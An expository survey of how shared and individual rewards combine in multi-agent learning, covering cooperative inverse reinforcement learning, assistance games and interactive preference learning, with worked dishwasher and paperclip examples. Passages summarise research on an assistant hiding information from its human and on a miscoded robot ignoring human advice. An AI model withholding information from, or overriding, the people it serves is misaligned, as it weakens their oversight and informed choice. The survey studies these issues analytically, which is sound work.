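# Learning reward functions that combine a shared task reward with the individual rewards of several agents

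## Rewards with a shared part and individual parts

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment and a reward function scores what happens. A team's reward often has a part shared by every member, such as whether the job got done, and individual parts that reflect each member's own preferences and penalties. Often no member knows all the parts. A learner, usually a robot or another program, then has to infer the missing ones from the others' behavior.

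*Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) uses the example of a human and a robot who share the task of unloading a dishwasher. The human does not trust the robot with fragile things and would rather take the glassware. The robot is safest with plates, because they stand upright in the rack. A good division of the work gives the glasses to the human and the plates to the robot, but the robot can only plan for this once it has learned what the human prefers.

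In this kitchen, the *state* is which items are still in the machine and who is holding what. An *action* is one move, such as lifting a glass. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of each action. The *reward* is a number an agent receives at each step, and each agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its rewards, usually with later steps counting slightly less. In a *Markov game*, several agents all see the state at each step and choose actions. Each receives a reward, and the next state depends on the current state and everyone's actions, possibly with some chance involved.

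*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward. Since people are not perfectly consistent, researchers often assume they are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value). When the rationality coefficient β is 0, they choose at random, and when it is large, they choose the best action nearly every time.

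Suppose β is 1, and taking a glass is worth 3 to the human while taking a plate is worth 1. The human then takes the glass about 88% of the time. Now suppose the robot starts out considering this hypothesis and its reverse, in which plates are worth 3 and glasses 1, equally likely. After watching the human take one glass, the robot should assign 88% probability to the human preferring glasses, and after a second glass, 98%. The robot's *belief* is this probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown reward.

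### The composite reward

Call the shared part R_task and the individual parts R_1 to R_n, one for each of n agents. The composite reward is

R = C(R_task, R_1, ..., R_n)

where C is some rule for combining them. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, the task reward depends on the state and on both agents' actions, while each individual reward depends on the state and on that agent's own action. Their C is a plain sum. An individual reward can also be read as a cost with the sign flipped: a bowl or a glass is smooth, a two-finger gripper may drop it, and so lifting it earns the robot a low individual reward.

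Adding the rewards together is convenient, but it fixes how much each one counts relative to the others. One point of human discomfort cancels one point of task progress, no matter who bears the discomfort, and measuring the human's preferences on a scale ten times larger would make them dominate the total. Designers sometimes set the relative weights by hand. *Assistax* (2025), a benchmark for assistive robots, adds a preference reward to the task reward and calibrates it to between 40% and 50% of the maximum reward the agents can get per step. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, presents the usual sum alongside an egalitarian alternative that maximises the return of the worst-off agent.

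The preferences in *Assistax* concern what the robot does to the person: how hard it presses, how fast it moves, and how often it makes new contact. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the definition they use cannot represent such preferences, because the human's individual reward takes only the human's action as input. The distrust in their dishwasher example can therefore be represented only indirectly, as a preference for handling the glasses oneself. I think this limitation matters because it determines how much the agents' interests can diverge.

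Zhao and colleagues argue for keeping the parts separate because a separate estimate of the human's preferences carries over to a new robot with different abilities, whereas the total learned with the old robot does not. The two parts may also need different inputs (a robot's constraint might involve time, and the human's might not). If the human already knows the robot's costs, the robot could learn the total that the human seems to be maximising, but in some teams the human does not know those costs.

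The learned reward must also keep track of which agent each individual part belongs to. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot can learn from someone's mornings that the person wants coffee, but nobody wants the robot to start wanting coffee too. Likewise, a robot that learns that the human likes handling glasses should leave the glasses alone, because that reward term should apply only to the human's actions.

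### Common composite and own composite

So far, "the team's reward" has been ambiguous, because the same task and individual rewards can be combined in two ways that can produce rather different games. In the *common composite*, every agent maximises the task reward plus all the agents' individual rewards. In the *own composite*, each agent maximises the task reward plus only its own individual reward.

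The two agents' preferences happen to be compatible in the example with glasses and plates, so it doesn't show the difference. Suppose instead that only a basket of cutlery and a rack of heavy pans remain, and that the cutlery is easier for both agents. The task reward is 4 if they split the work and 0 if they both reach for the same thing and get in each other's way. Handling the cutlery gives the human an individual reward of 2 and the robot 1, while handling the pans gives either of them 0.

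| Human takes | Robot takes | Task reward | Human's individual reward | Robot's individual reward | Common composite, for both | Own composites (human, robot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cutlery | pans | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6, 4 |
| pans | cutlery | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| cutlery | cutlery | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2, 1 |
| pans | pans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |

Under the common composite, both agents prefer that the human take the cutlery, for a total of 6. Under the own composite, the human still does best when it takes the cutlery, but the robot scores 5 if it gets the cutlery and 4 if it does not. Both agents would rather split the work than collide, but they prefer different splits, a pattern game theorists call the Battle of the Sexes.

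The two composites disagree less than they seem to, because each agent's best reply to any given choice by the other is the same under both. The human's own composite leaves out only the robot's individual reward, which the human's choice does not affect. Either split is a *Nash equilibrium* under both composites, meaning that no agent gains by switching alone. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) studies games with this structure, called *potential games*. In these games a single function, the potential, rises or falls by exactly as much as an agent gains or loses when it alone changes its choice. In the table, the common composite is the potential. Selfish agents who improve their own composites one at a time therefore raise the common total, though they may stop at 5 when 6 is available.

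There are also positions between the two. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, give each agent its own reward plus λ times the average of the others' rewards. An agent with λ = 0 is purely selfish. With n agents, they all maximise the same total if every agent has λ = n − 1, and their rewards always sum to zero if every agent has λ = −1. Their model has no separate task reward, but one is easy to add to the table. The robot then gets 4 + 2λ when it takes the pans and the human takes the cutlery, and 5 when they swap. Once λ passes one half, the robot ranks the two splits as the human does, even though their interests coincide fully only at λ = 1.

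The conflict becomes serious when one agent's action affects another's individual reward. Suppose the cutlery includes sharp knives, and the human's individual reward drops by 6 if the robot handles them. If the human has taken the pans, the common composite when the robot takes the cutlery drops from 5 to −1, so it would be better for the robot to take the pans too, which gives 0. But the robot's own composite is still 5 for the cutlery and 0 for the pans, so it takes the cutlery. The prisoner's dilemma is the familiar example. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but Garrido-Merchán notes that mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium if each player's reward becomes the sum of both rewards.

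The same problem can arise over time even when no agent's reward depends directly on another agent's action. Leonardos and colleagues give a two-state example. In one state agent A receives 2 per step and agent B receives nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. Each agent picks 0 or 1, and the state flips if the picks differ. Rewards are constant within each state, so the agents conflict only over which state comes next. In A's good state, A wants the picks to match and B wants them to differ, so no pair of deterministic policies is stable. Under a common composite reward, the total is 2 at every step and the conflict disappears. The result for the cutlery and pans applies to one-shot choices and may not hold when actions change the state.

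Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, state that the sum of the cars' rewards is a potential if each car's reward depends only on its own state and action, and no car's action alters the way another car's state changes. Their proof requires every other car's trajectory to stay the same when one car changes its policy, as it would if the cars followed fixed plans. Drivers who brake on seeing the car ahead brake violate this requirement, so the result seems to apply to only some of the traffic it is meant for.

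*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) follows the usual classification, in which agents are *cooperative* if they share one reward, *competitive* if their rewards sum to zero, and in a *mixed-motive* setting if their rewards are partly aligned. The common composite always gives a cooperative setting, and the own composite usually gives a mixed-motive one.

The same review writes the cooperative objective as the average of the agents' rewards, but averaging the agents' own composites does not give the common composite. With two agents, the average keeps the full task reward but halves each individual reward. A change that lowers the task reward by 1 point and raises the individual rewards by 1.5 points in total therefore increases the common composite but decreases the average.

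### Who knows what

Whose reward counts is a separate question from who knows that reward. In *Assistax*, both agents receive the human's preferences as part of their observations, so neither has to infer them. Research on reward inference assumes that less information is available at the start.

The clearest case is the *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, also called an *assistance game*, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward but only the human knows what it is. Both players know the prior, which is the probability of each possible reward before play begins. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that, given a particular human policy, either player can therefore compute the robot's belief about the reward from what has happened so far. The human can then take that belief into account when choosing an action.

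The dishwasher robot starts out knowing the task reward and its own individual reward, but not the human's, while the human knows all three. When more people are involved, knowledge of the rewards is spread among them. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, consider a robot that acts for several humans, each with a private payoff, and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs.

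Finally, *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, 2017) considers the case where neither player knows the reward function at the start, but the human observes each reward as it arrives. In its running example, the human likes either tea or coffee, without knowing which, and each morning gets 1 point for the right drink and 0 for the other, less 0.1 if the human has to prepare it. If the robot waits a day and then copies the human's first choice, the expected reward is 0.5 a day, because that choice was a guess. If the robot did nothing, the human could learn which drink is right and then earn 0.9 a day. The best plan is for the robot to make a drink on the first day so that the human can find out, let the human choose on the second, and serve that choice from then on, earning a full point a day.

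| Pattern | What the human knows | What the robot knows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human knows everything, robot nothing | The whole reward | Only the prior | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues |
| Robot lacks one part | Task reward and both individual rewards | Task reward and its own individual reward | Zhao and colleagues |
| Each knows only its own part | Each person's own payoff | None of the people's payoffs | Fickinger and colleagues |
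| Nobody knows, someone observes | Nothing certain at first, then each reward as it arrives | Only the prior, then the human's actions | Chan |

How people use their private knowledge depends on how the rewards are combined. In a CIRL game, the human gains whenever the robot learns the true reward, so the human has a reason to teach it. Fickinger and colleagues warn that people may have a reason to mislead the robot when each cares about a private payoff and the robot maximizes the sum. An inference method that works in one situation can fail in the other, even if the robot starts with the same uncertainty in both.

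### Individual rewards that nobody cares about

Confusingly, "individual reward" can also mean a training signal derived from the team reward. When agents train on a single team reward, it can be hard to tell which agents' actions helped. One agent's helpful action and another's harmful one may cancel out, leaving a score from which neither can learn. Engineers therefore split the team reward into a separate signal for each agent. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) does this with a large language model, which ranks behaviour agent by agent so that each agent can have its own reward function. These rewards help the agents learn but do not represent the agents' own preferences.

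An older method, the *difference reward*, makes the distinction exact by paying each agent the team's reward minus what the team would have received had that agent taken a fixed default action. Garrido-Merchán proves that this leaves every best reply unchanged, and therefore also the equilibria in which no agent randomises, because the subtracted amount does not depend on what the agent actually does.

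Suppose two robots without preferences choose between the cutlery and the pans, so that only the task reward of 4 or 0 remains, and the first robot's default is "pans". When that robot takes the cutlery and its partner takes the pans, its difference reward is 4 − 0 = 4. When they swap, it is 4 − 4 = 0. Anyone who read these figures as preferences would conclude that the first robot likes cutlery. Changing the default to "cutlery" reverses the figures, though neither the job nor the robot has changed. A real individual reward does not depend on the choice of default, and it can change which split is best. If the human's 2 points for cutlery are removed from the earlier table, the best split under the common composite gives the robot the cutlery, for a total of 5 against 4.

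## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed CIRL as a formal version of the value alignment problem, which is how to make a machine pursue what people want when nobody can write that down exactly.

### The definition

A CIRL game is a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs, written as

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

| Symbol | Meaning | At the dishwasher |
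|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Where each item is |
| A_H, A_R | The actions open to the human and the robot | Lifting a glass, stacking a plate |
| T(s′ \| s, a_H, a_R) | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | Whether the glass reaches the shelf |
| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ | How strongly the human prefers glasses to plates |
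| R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | The reward that both players receive | Progress with the job, plus the human's preference |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | The probability of each starting state and each θ | What both players expect of people in general |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 | How much later steps count |

The starting state and θ are drawn from P₀, and θ then stays fixed. Only the human sees θ, but both the human and the robot know P₀. At every step, both see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward. The human's policy may depend on θ and on the whole history of states and actions, while the robot's may depend only on that history. The history contains no past rewards, so the robot has to learn θ from the human's actions.

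An optimal policy pair maximizes the expected discounted reward, averaged over P₀. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding such a pair reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, and that the robot's belief about θ is all it needs to remember about the past.

With ordinary IRL, the robot could learn a reward for having coffee itself. CIRL prevents this because the robot and the human share a reward that depends on whether the human has coffee. The robot's objective is always to maximize R under the true θ, and only its belief about θ changes. If the human switches permanently to tea before the game starts, the robot ends up making tea under the same objective.

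Ordinary IRL has another flaw, which is harder to fix. It assumes that the human pursues the reward efficiently, but making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. A better teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is. The robot might ask what a button does, or make a bad cup under supervision. All of this delays the first cup, but it can still be the best strategy in a CIRL game because later cups also add to the reward.

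### Paperclips and staples

An example from the same paper shows when teaching the robot is worth the reward given up to do so. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with a uniform prior on θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items, either two of a kind or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each, and the game ends.

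The robot moves last and will learn nothing more, so it should maximize its expected reward. Because the reward is linear in θ, the expected reward depends only on m, the robot's average estimate of θ. Ninety staples have an expected reward of 90(1 − m), ninety paperclips 90m, and fifty of each 50 regardless of m. The robot therefore makes the mixture when m lies between 4/9 and 5/9, and otherwise makes 90 of whichever kind it thinks the human prefers.

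Suppose the human acts as if alone, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call *demonstration by expert*. The human makes two staples if θ is below 1/2, two paperclips if it is above 1/2, and one of each if it equals 1/2. A robot that expects this and sees two staples infers that θ is between 0 and 1/2, so it estimates θ as 1/4 and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 1/2 and makes 50 of each.

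For a human with θ = 0.49, the three possible demonstrations lead to these totals:

| Human makes | Worth | Robot replies with | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 immediately and gains 4.10 from the robot's better reply. The same comparison works for any θ. Making two staples leads to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to a total value of 51. One of each is therefore better than two staples when 92(1 − θ) < 51, or θ > 41/92 ≈ 0.446. It is better than two paperclips when 92θ < 51, or θ < 51/92 ≈ 0.554. A human whose θ lies between those two values should signal near-indifference, even though that human values one kind of item more unless θ = 0.5.

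The robot has no reason to change its replies once the human behaves this way. If the human makes one of each, θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, and its average is still 1/2. If the human makes two staples, the average is about 0.22. So the two policies are best responses to each other. If the robot expects the human to demonstrate as if alone, doing so is not the human's best response, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach.

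The average gain from signaling in this game is tiny, since most values of θ need no special signal. Expert demonstration earns 69 on average (92 items of the preferred kind, worth 3/4 each on average), and the signaling policy earns 69.27. A robot that knew θ from the start would raise the total only to 69.28, so signaling recovers nearly all the reward lost because the robot doesn't know θ. Signaling too often lowers the reward. A human who made one of each item for every θ between 1/3 and 2/3 would earn 68.1 on average, less than with expert demonstration.

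### Demonstrations on a grid

For larger games Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the human's best teaching. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with θ as the weights. The robot's IRL algorithm looks for weights that would make a person collect the same feature totals as the demonstration did. The instructive human therefore chooses the path τ that maximizes

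φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) stands for the feature totals along the path, φ_θ for the totals the robot would expect on average from someone with the true θ, and η for the weight on teaching. With η = 0 the human simply collects reward.

In the experiment, a simulated human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the time. The robot then starts from a random cell and drives itself, using the reward it has inferred. The experiment tested both kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, with either 3 or 10 features. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ. Two secondary measures were how far the inferred reward and the behavior it implies were from the true ones. Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure (F > 962, p < 0.0001). Their advantage on the secondary measures was larger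 with 3 features, which suggests that fewer features are easier to teach.

In one of the maps in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", the expert goes straight to the spot with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. A more instructive path passes through both high-reward areas.

The experiments also varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behavior, many different rewards predict the same path, so the human's demonstration can't show the robot which of them is correct.

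The large F value means the difference was very consistent, but it does not measure how much the reward differed. The "human" was a program that knew the robot's algorithm and had its η tuned in advance. The experiment shows that such teaching would work on an IRL robot, but it did not test whether people teach this way.

### Why a shared payoff should produce teaching

Nothing in a CIRL reward pays the human for teaching or the robot for asking. The argument that they will do so anyway needs four premises:

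1. The payoffs are identical, so the human gains from every improvement in the robot's choices.
2. The human knows θ and therefore has something to teach.
3. Both start from the same correct prior, so the human can work out what the robot will conclude from an action, and evidence moves the robot toward the truth.
4. They have agreed on a joint policy, so the robot reads each action as the human meant it.

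Given these premises, the human should take an informative action whenever it loses less reward now than it adds through the robot's later choices, and the robot should learn from that action. With θ = 0.49, the loss was 0.02 and the gain was 4.10. The reasoning is sound within the game, but each premise is open to dispute outside it.

### Identical payoffs

It is hard to give a robot a payoff that nobody can write down. Training in simulation can avoid this problem, because the simulator can use θ to compute the payoff without revealing θ to the robot. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) did this in *AssistanceZero*, using a Minecraft-like building game with more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. Each episode starts with a house plan that the simulated human can see but the assistant cannot. Both gain a point for each correct block and lose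 a point for each wrong one.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, largely failed at this. The shared reward also depends on what the human does, so it is a noisy measure of the assistant's own actions. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated prediction from action by using a network to predict the human's next moves and the rewards, and a search procedure to plan with those predictions. With this assistant, the simulated human needed 158 building actions, compared with 200 when working alone, and the pair completed about 80% of the house instead of 71%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions, and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, the assistant removed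 the others.

So engineers can train an assistant on a shared payoff with a hidden θ, at least where they can sample realistic goals and have a good model of the human. This training does not guarantee that the assistant will stay appropriately uncertain about goals unlike those it trained on.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, raise a more surprising objection. They prove that when neither player sees the whole state, an assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even though it shares the human's payoff. An assistant interferes when it chooses an action that leaves the human with a less informative observation than another action with the same effect on the world and the same reward.

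Suppose a dishwasher robot cannot speak but knows that a knife has come loose inside. It could leave the temperature display dark as a prearranged warning, so that the human loses the temperature reading but learns about the knife, which matters more. Emmons and colleagues find two further motives for hiding information. If the human simply picks whatever looks best at the moment, hiding something can make the human's next choice reveal their preferences. And if the human is Boltzmann-rational and makes more mistakes when there is more to consider, the assistant may withhold information to make the decision easier.

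The paper's own results soften the objection. If interference is judged over the assistant's whole policy, so that the dark display counts as a message, some optimal policy pair always avoids it. The assistant's motive to interfere as a way of testing preferences disappears if the human plays optimally or can communicate those preferences. Interference may leave a human who knows the assistant's policy less certain, but the human's beliefs remain calibrated. The motive that comes from human error is harder to dismiss, because the assistant is then hiding things for the human's own good. Identical payoffs give the assistant a reason to learn θ, but they don't guarantee that it will be open with the human.

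### A human who knows θ

In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, Chan (2026) calls it "very weird" to assume that people know their own reward function. Chan's example is durian, which few people can judge before tasting it. The tea-or-coffee game is another example.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, worked out how a robot can help such a person. The human and robot face several options with unknown payouts. In each round the human suggests an option, the robot picks that one or another, and only the human sees the payout. If the human always suggests whatever has paid best so far, and the robot always picks the most frequent suggestion, the pair can get stuck on an inferior option. The robot can avoid this by trying every option at longer and longer intervals and otherwise picking the most frequent suggestion. The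 share of bad choices then shrinks to zero, provided the human suggests the option with the best record more often than any other.

Some people who learn badly alone are easy to help. For example, when payouts are 0 or 1, a human might repeat an option after a 1 and switch after a 0. Alone, this human never stops returning to bad options. But the robot knows which option it picked last, so it can infer the exact payout from the human's next suggestion, and the pair can do as well as the best possible learner who sees every payout. As in the paperclip game, the pair's success depends on how much the human's actions reveal.

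The argument for teaching can therefore still hold when the human does not yet know θ, but the robot then needs a belief about the human's belief, which is a much larger object than a belief about θ. Chan thinks few people adopted assistance games because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. In the companion post, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan adds that the bandit setting may be too simple to be interesting, and that the work needed data from real people.

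*The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further and questions whether θ exists. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. If Berlin was right, the robot's uncertainty about which utility function a person has leaves out the possibility that the person has none. The best reply is probably to let θ represent less than all of a person's values. Laidlaw and colleagues use it for any information that encodes the goal, such as a house plan or the tests that a program should pass. People can have a definite house in mind without having a definite exchange rate between liberty and equality. This reply defends CIRL for bounded tasks but partly gives up on it as a general account of human values.

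### A correct common prior

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a programming mistake makes a robot disregard human advice. The robot chooses between a risky action worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe one worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human can recommend either. In 10% of cases the robot has a sign error and calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. It then expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. When θ is 1, the human receives −50. This happens 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to the expected reward. No other case yields more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value however well the human plays. Carey notes that an error in the prior can cause the same problem.

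*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* offers a partial answer for robots whose prior is merely lopsided. A human and a robot are building one of two block shapes, with one block each still to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 20%. A human acting as if alone would always place a side block if they wanted A, and half the time if they wanted B. After seeing a side block, a robot that expects this behavior raises its probability of A only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If the human places the top block instead, the robot becomes certain of B, so neither move gets the human shape A.

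A robot that expects to be taught interprets the side block differently. A human who wanted B would do slightly better by starting on top, because that would make the goal clear even to an error-prone robot. A side block must therefore mean that the human wants A. If the human is fully rational, this robot becomes certain of A after one move, as long as its prior does not rule A out.

The proof covers games in which every goal has its own signaling action and signaling does not reduce the reward. It does not cover the paperclip game, because three demonstrations cannot distinguish infinitely many values of θ. The result also does not help with Carey's sign error, where the robot's hypotheses do not include the true reward, a problem much harder to recover from than giving the true reward too low a probability.

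### An agreed joint policy

An optimal policy pair is the best that two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players in this way is "clearly infeasible in reality". Suppose that the robot in the paperclip game follows a reversed code, in which two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". A human with θ = 0.1 who knows the code makes two paperclips, gets 90 staples and earns 81.2, slightly less than the 82.8 available under the natural code. Neither player gains by changing alone. But if the human doesn't know the code and makes two staples, the robot produces 90 paperclips and the total falls to 10.8.

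A robot that wrongly expects teaching can also do worse than one that expects none. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with a common payoff, a teaching human paired with a robot that takes actions literally does better than a literal human paired with a robot that expects teaching. In the block-shape example, if people want A 20% of the time, the literal robot builds the wrong shape 20% of the time with either kind of human. The robot that expects teaching makes no mistakes with a teaching human, but it builds the wrong shape 40% of the time with a literal one, because half of those who want B happen to start at the side. A designer who does not know how users behave therefore has good reason to choose the literal robot, even though it leaves people who want A with no way to get it.

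Players may be able to learn to coordinate without an advance agreement. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which only the human sees each round's preference. The human's algorithm works out a joint plan from past preferences, plays its own half and rarely revises the plan. The assistant keeps a separate record for each human action and learns which reply earns the highest reward. Over time, the pair's average reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, and most researchers believe they are not. Agreeing in advance on a code for announcing changes of plan lets the players learn faster but does not raise the 63% guarantee.

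This answers the objection, but for a different game. The assistant sees the reward after every round, unlike the robot in the 2016 definition, and the human has to follow a demanding algorithm. The dishwasher example is a long interaction under one fixed preference, a case that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave for later work.

### A robot with its own costs, and several humans

CIRL can represent some penalties specific to the robot. The shared reward depends on the robot's action, so it can be lower when a robot with a clumsy gripper lifts a glass, as long as the human knows about the gripper. A penalty that only the robot knows about does not fit the model, because the reduction to a single-agent problem requires θ to be the only private information. A human who is unaware of the gripper cannot predict how the robot will respond to a lesson. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list an assistant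 with private information as one of the future extensions. Emmons and colleagues study games that allow such information, and it is one source of the interference they found.

A cost that counts only for the robot would give each player its own composite reward, which would break CIRL's premise that both players share one reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast CIRL with the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employee has desires that the employer does not share. In CIRL, all misalignment comes from the robot's incomplete knowledge of the shared reward.

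They also leave out groups of people with competing objectives, and suggest that a robot serving such a group would raise questions of mechanism design, the study of rules that give self-interested people the right incentives. Fickinger and colleagues study that case and note that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to it. In their game, the humans first demonstrate which options they like, and then the robot acts for all of them. Someone who wants to mislead the robot has to choose an option they like less while demonstrating, and Fickinger and colleagues explore how far this loss discourages lying. In a version of the paperclip game with several humans, it would discourage very little lying, since a person who demonstrates falsely risks at most two items to influence what the robot does with ninety.

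## Learning a partner's individual reward during a joint task

The dishwasher robot has less to learn than the robot in a CIRL game, since the human's preferences are the only thing it doesn't know. But it has to learn them during the task, from a human who is busy unloading and may never stop to give a demonstration. Zhao and colleagues call this kind of game *Interactive Contribution Preference Learning* (ICPL).

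### A game with three rewards

In an ICPL game, both players maximize the common composite

R = R_task(s, a_R, a_H, s′; θ_T) + R_robot(s, a_R, s′; θ_R) + R_human(s, a_H, s′; θ_H)

Here s′ is the state that follows the two actions, and each θ holds the parameters of one reward. Only θ_H is hidden from the robot. At each step the players act simultaneously and then observe each other's actions. They do not see the reward for each step, only the total once the task is finished.

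| | CIRL | ICPL |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | One reward for both players | One composite for both players |
| What the human knows | All of θ | θ_T, θ_R and θ_H |
| What the robot has to infer | All of θ | θ_H only |
| What the unknown reward may depend on | The state and both actions | The human's own action and the states before and after it |
| The robot's own costs | Part of the shared reward, if they appear at all | A separate term that both players know |
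| Evidence about the reward | The human's actions | The human's actions, and the total at the end of each job |

### ICPL as a special case of CIRL

Two small changes turn an ICPL game into a CIRL game. The first adds θ_T and θ_R to the state, where both players can see them and they never change. The second replaces each reward that depends on the next state with its average over the possible next states, which leaves the expected value of every policy unchanged. θ_H is then the only hidden quantity, only the human sees it, and the payoffs are identical. If both players also know the prior, the game meets the CIRL definition. The theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then apply to θ_H, and the human in an optimal pair may well teach the robot.

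Unlike a CIRL robot, the robot here could get a signal about the human's individual rewards. If the same pair unloads the dishwasher again the next day, the robot could subtract the task reward and its own individual rewards from the first day's total, leaving the sum of the human's. The learners that Zhao and colleagues propose don't use this signal, so in practice they treat the problem as CIRL.

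The reverse inclusion also nearly holds. The human's reward in ICPL may depend on the next state, and a designer could make the state record what the robot has just done. The reward could then include a penalty for "the robot is holding a glass". Zhao and colleagues do not do this.

They distinguish the two games by purpose instead. They say the players in CIRL focus entirely on bringing the learner's values into line with the teacher's, while the players in ICPL balance several objectives. This seems an unfair description of CIRL, where learning is also only a means to a higher score.

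Since ICPL is not a new kind of game, its value depends on how separating the rewards helps the learner. The separation produces an estimate that carries over to a new robot, and it also leaves less to learn. In Zhao and colleagues' experimental tidying task, each agent can pick up one of three kinds of object or do nothing. A reward for every pair of actions therefore needs 16 numbers per state, while the human's individual reward needs four. The separation also lets the robot discount whatever the human did for the sake of the task or the robot, as the example below shows.

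*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) starts with separate reward functions for the human and the robot. In its leader-assistant model, the robot adopts the human's reward function, while in its equal-partners model, the robot keeps its own and tries to steer the human toward a better way of doing the task. In one experiment, people used a joystick to direct a robot arm to one of two bottles, and the robot had its own preferred order for the bottles. A robot that always followed its own preference performed best by definition, but users trusted it less. A robot that guided the users who were willing to adapt and gave way to the rest outperformed one that always gave way, and users trusted the two about equally.

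Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, also keep the rewards separate. In their simulated search for threats, a software agent advises a person at each site whether to send in an armored robot first, which is safer but slower. The person and the agent may weigh health against time differently. Twelve engineering students each completed three missions of 40 sites. They trusted the agent most when it learned and adopted their weights. When the agent used the learned weights only to predict what the person would do and still optimized its own, there was no significant gain in trust. Neither study tested a robot that adds the two rewards together, so they don't show whether the ICPL compromise would keep both the trust and the performance.

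### The Bayesian Learner

Zhao and colleagues call their basic algorithm the *Bayesian Learner*. In a constructed example of how it works, one glass and one plate remain in the machine, and each agent takes one. Finishing the task is worth 3. The robot's individual reward is 1 for the glass and 4 for the plate. The human's is either 5 for the glass and 1 for the plate, or the reverse.

The robot starts with a list of candidate values of θ_H, called hypotheses, and gives each the same probability. Here there are two, "prefers glass" and "prefers plate", at 50% each.

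For each hypothesis and each action open to the human, the robot then computes the *best-case reward*:

r_bc(s, a_H; θ_H) = the largest expected R the team could get in this step, over all the robot's actions a_R

The human has to act without knowing what the robot is about to do, so the model assumes that the human optimistically expects the robot to make the best complementary move. If the human takes the glass, the robot's best move is to take the plate, and vice versa. Zhao and colleagues regard acting on this guess as a mild form of teaching, since a human who reaches for the glass also shows that they expect the robot to take the plate.

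| | Human takes glass, robot takes plate | Human takes plate, robot takes glass | Chance that the human takes the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human prefers glass | 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 97% |
| Human prefers plate | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | 3 + 1 + 5 = 9 | 38% |

The last column comes from the Boltzmann model,

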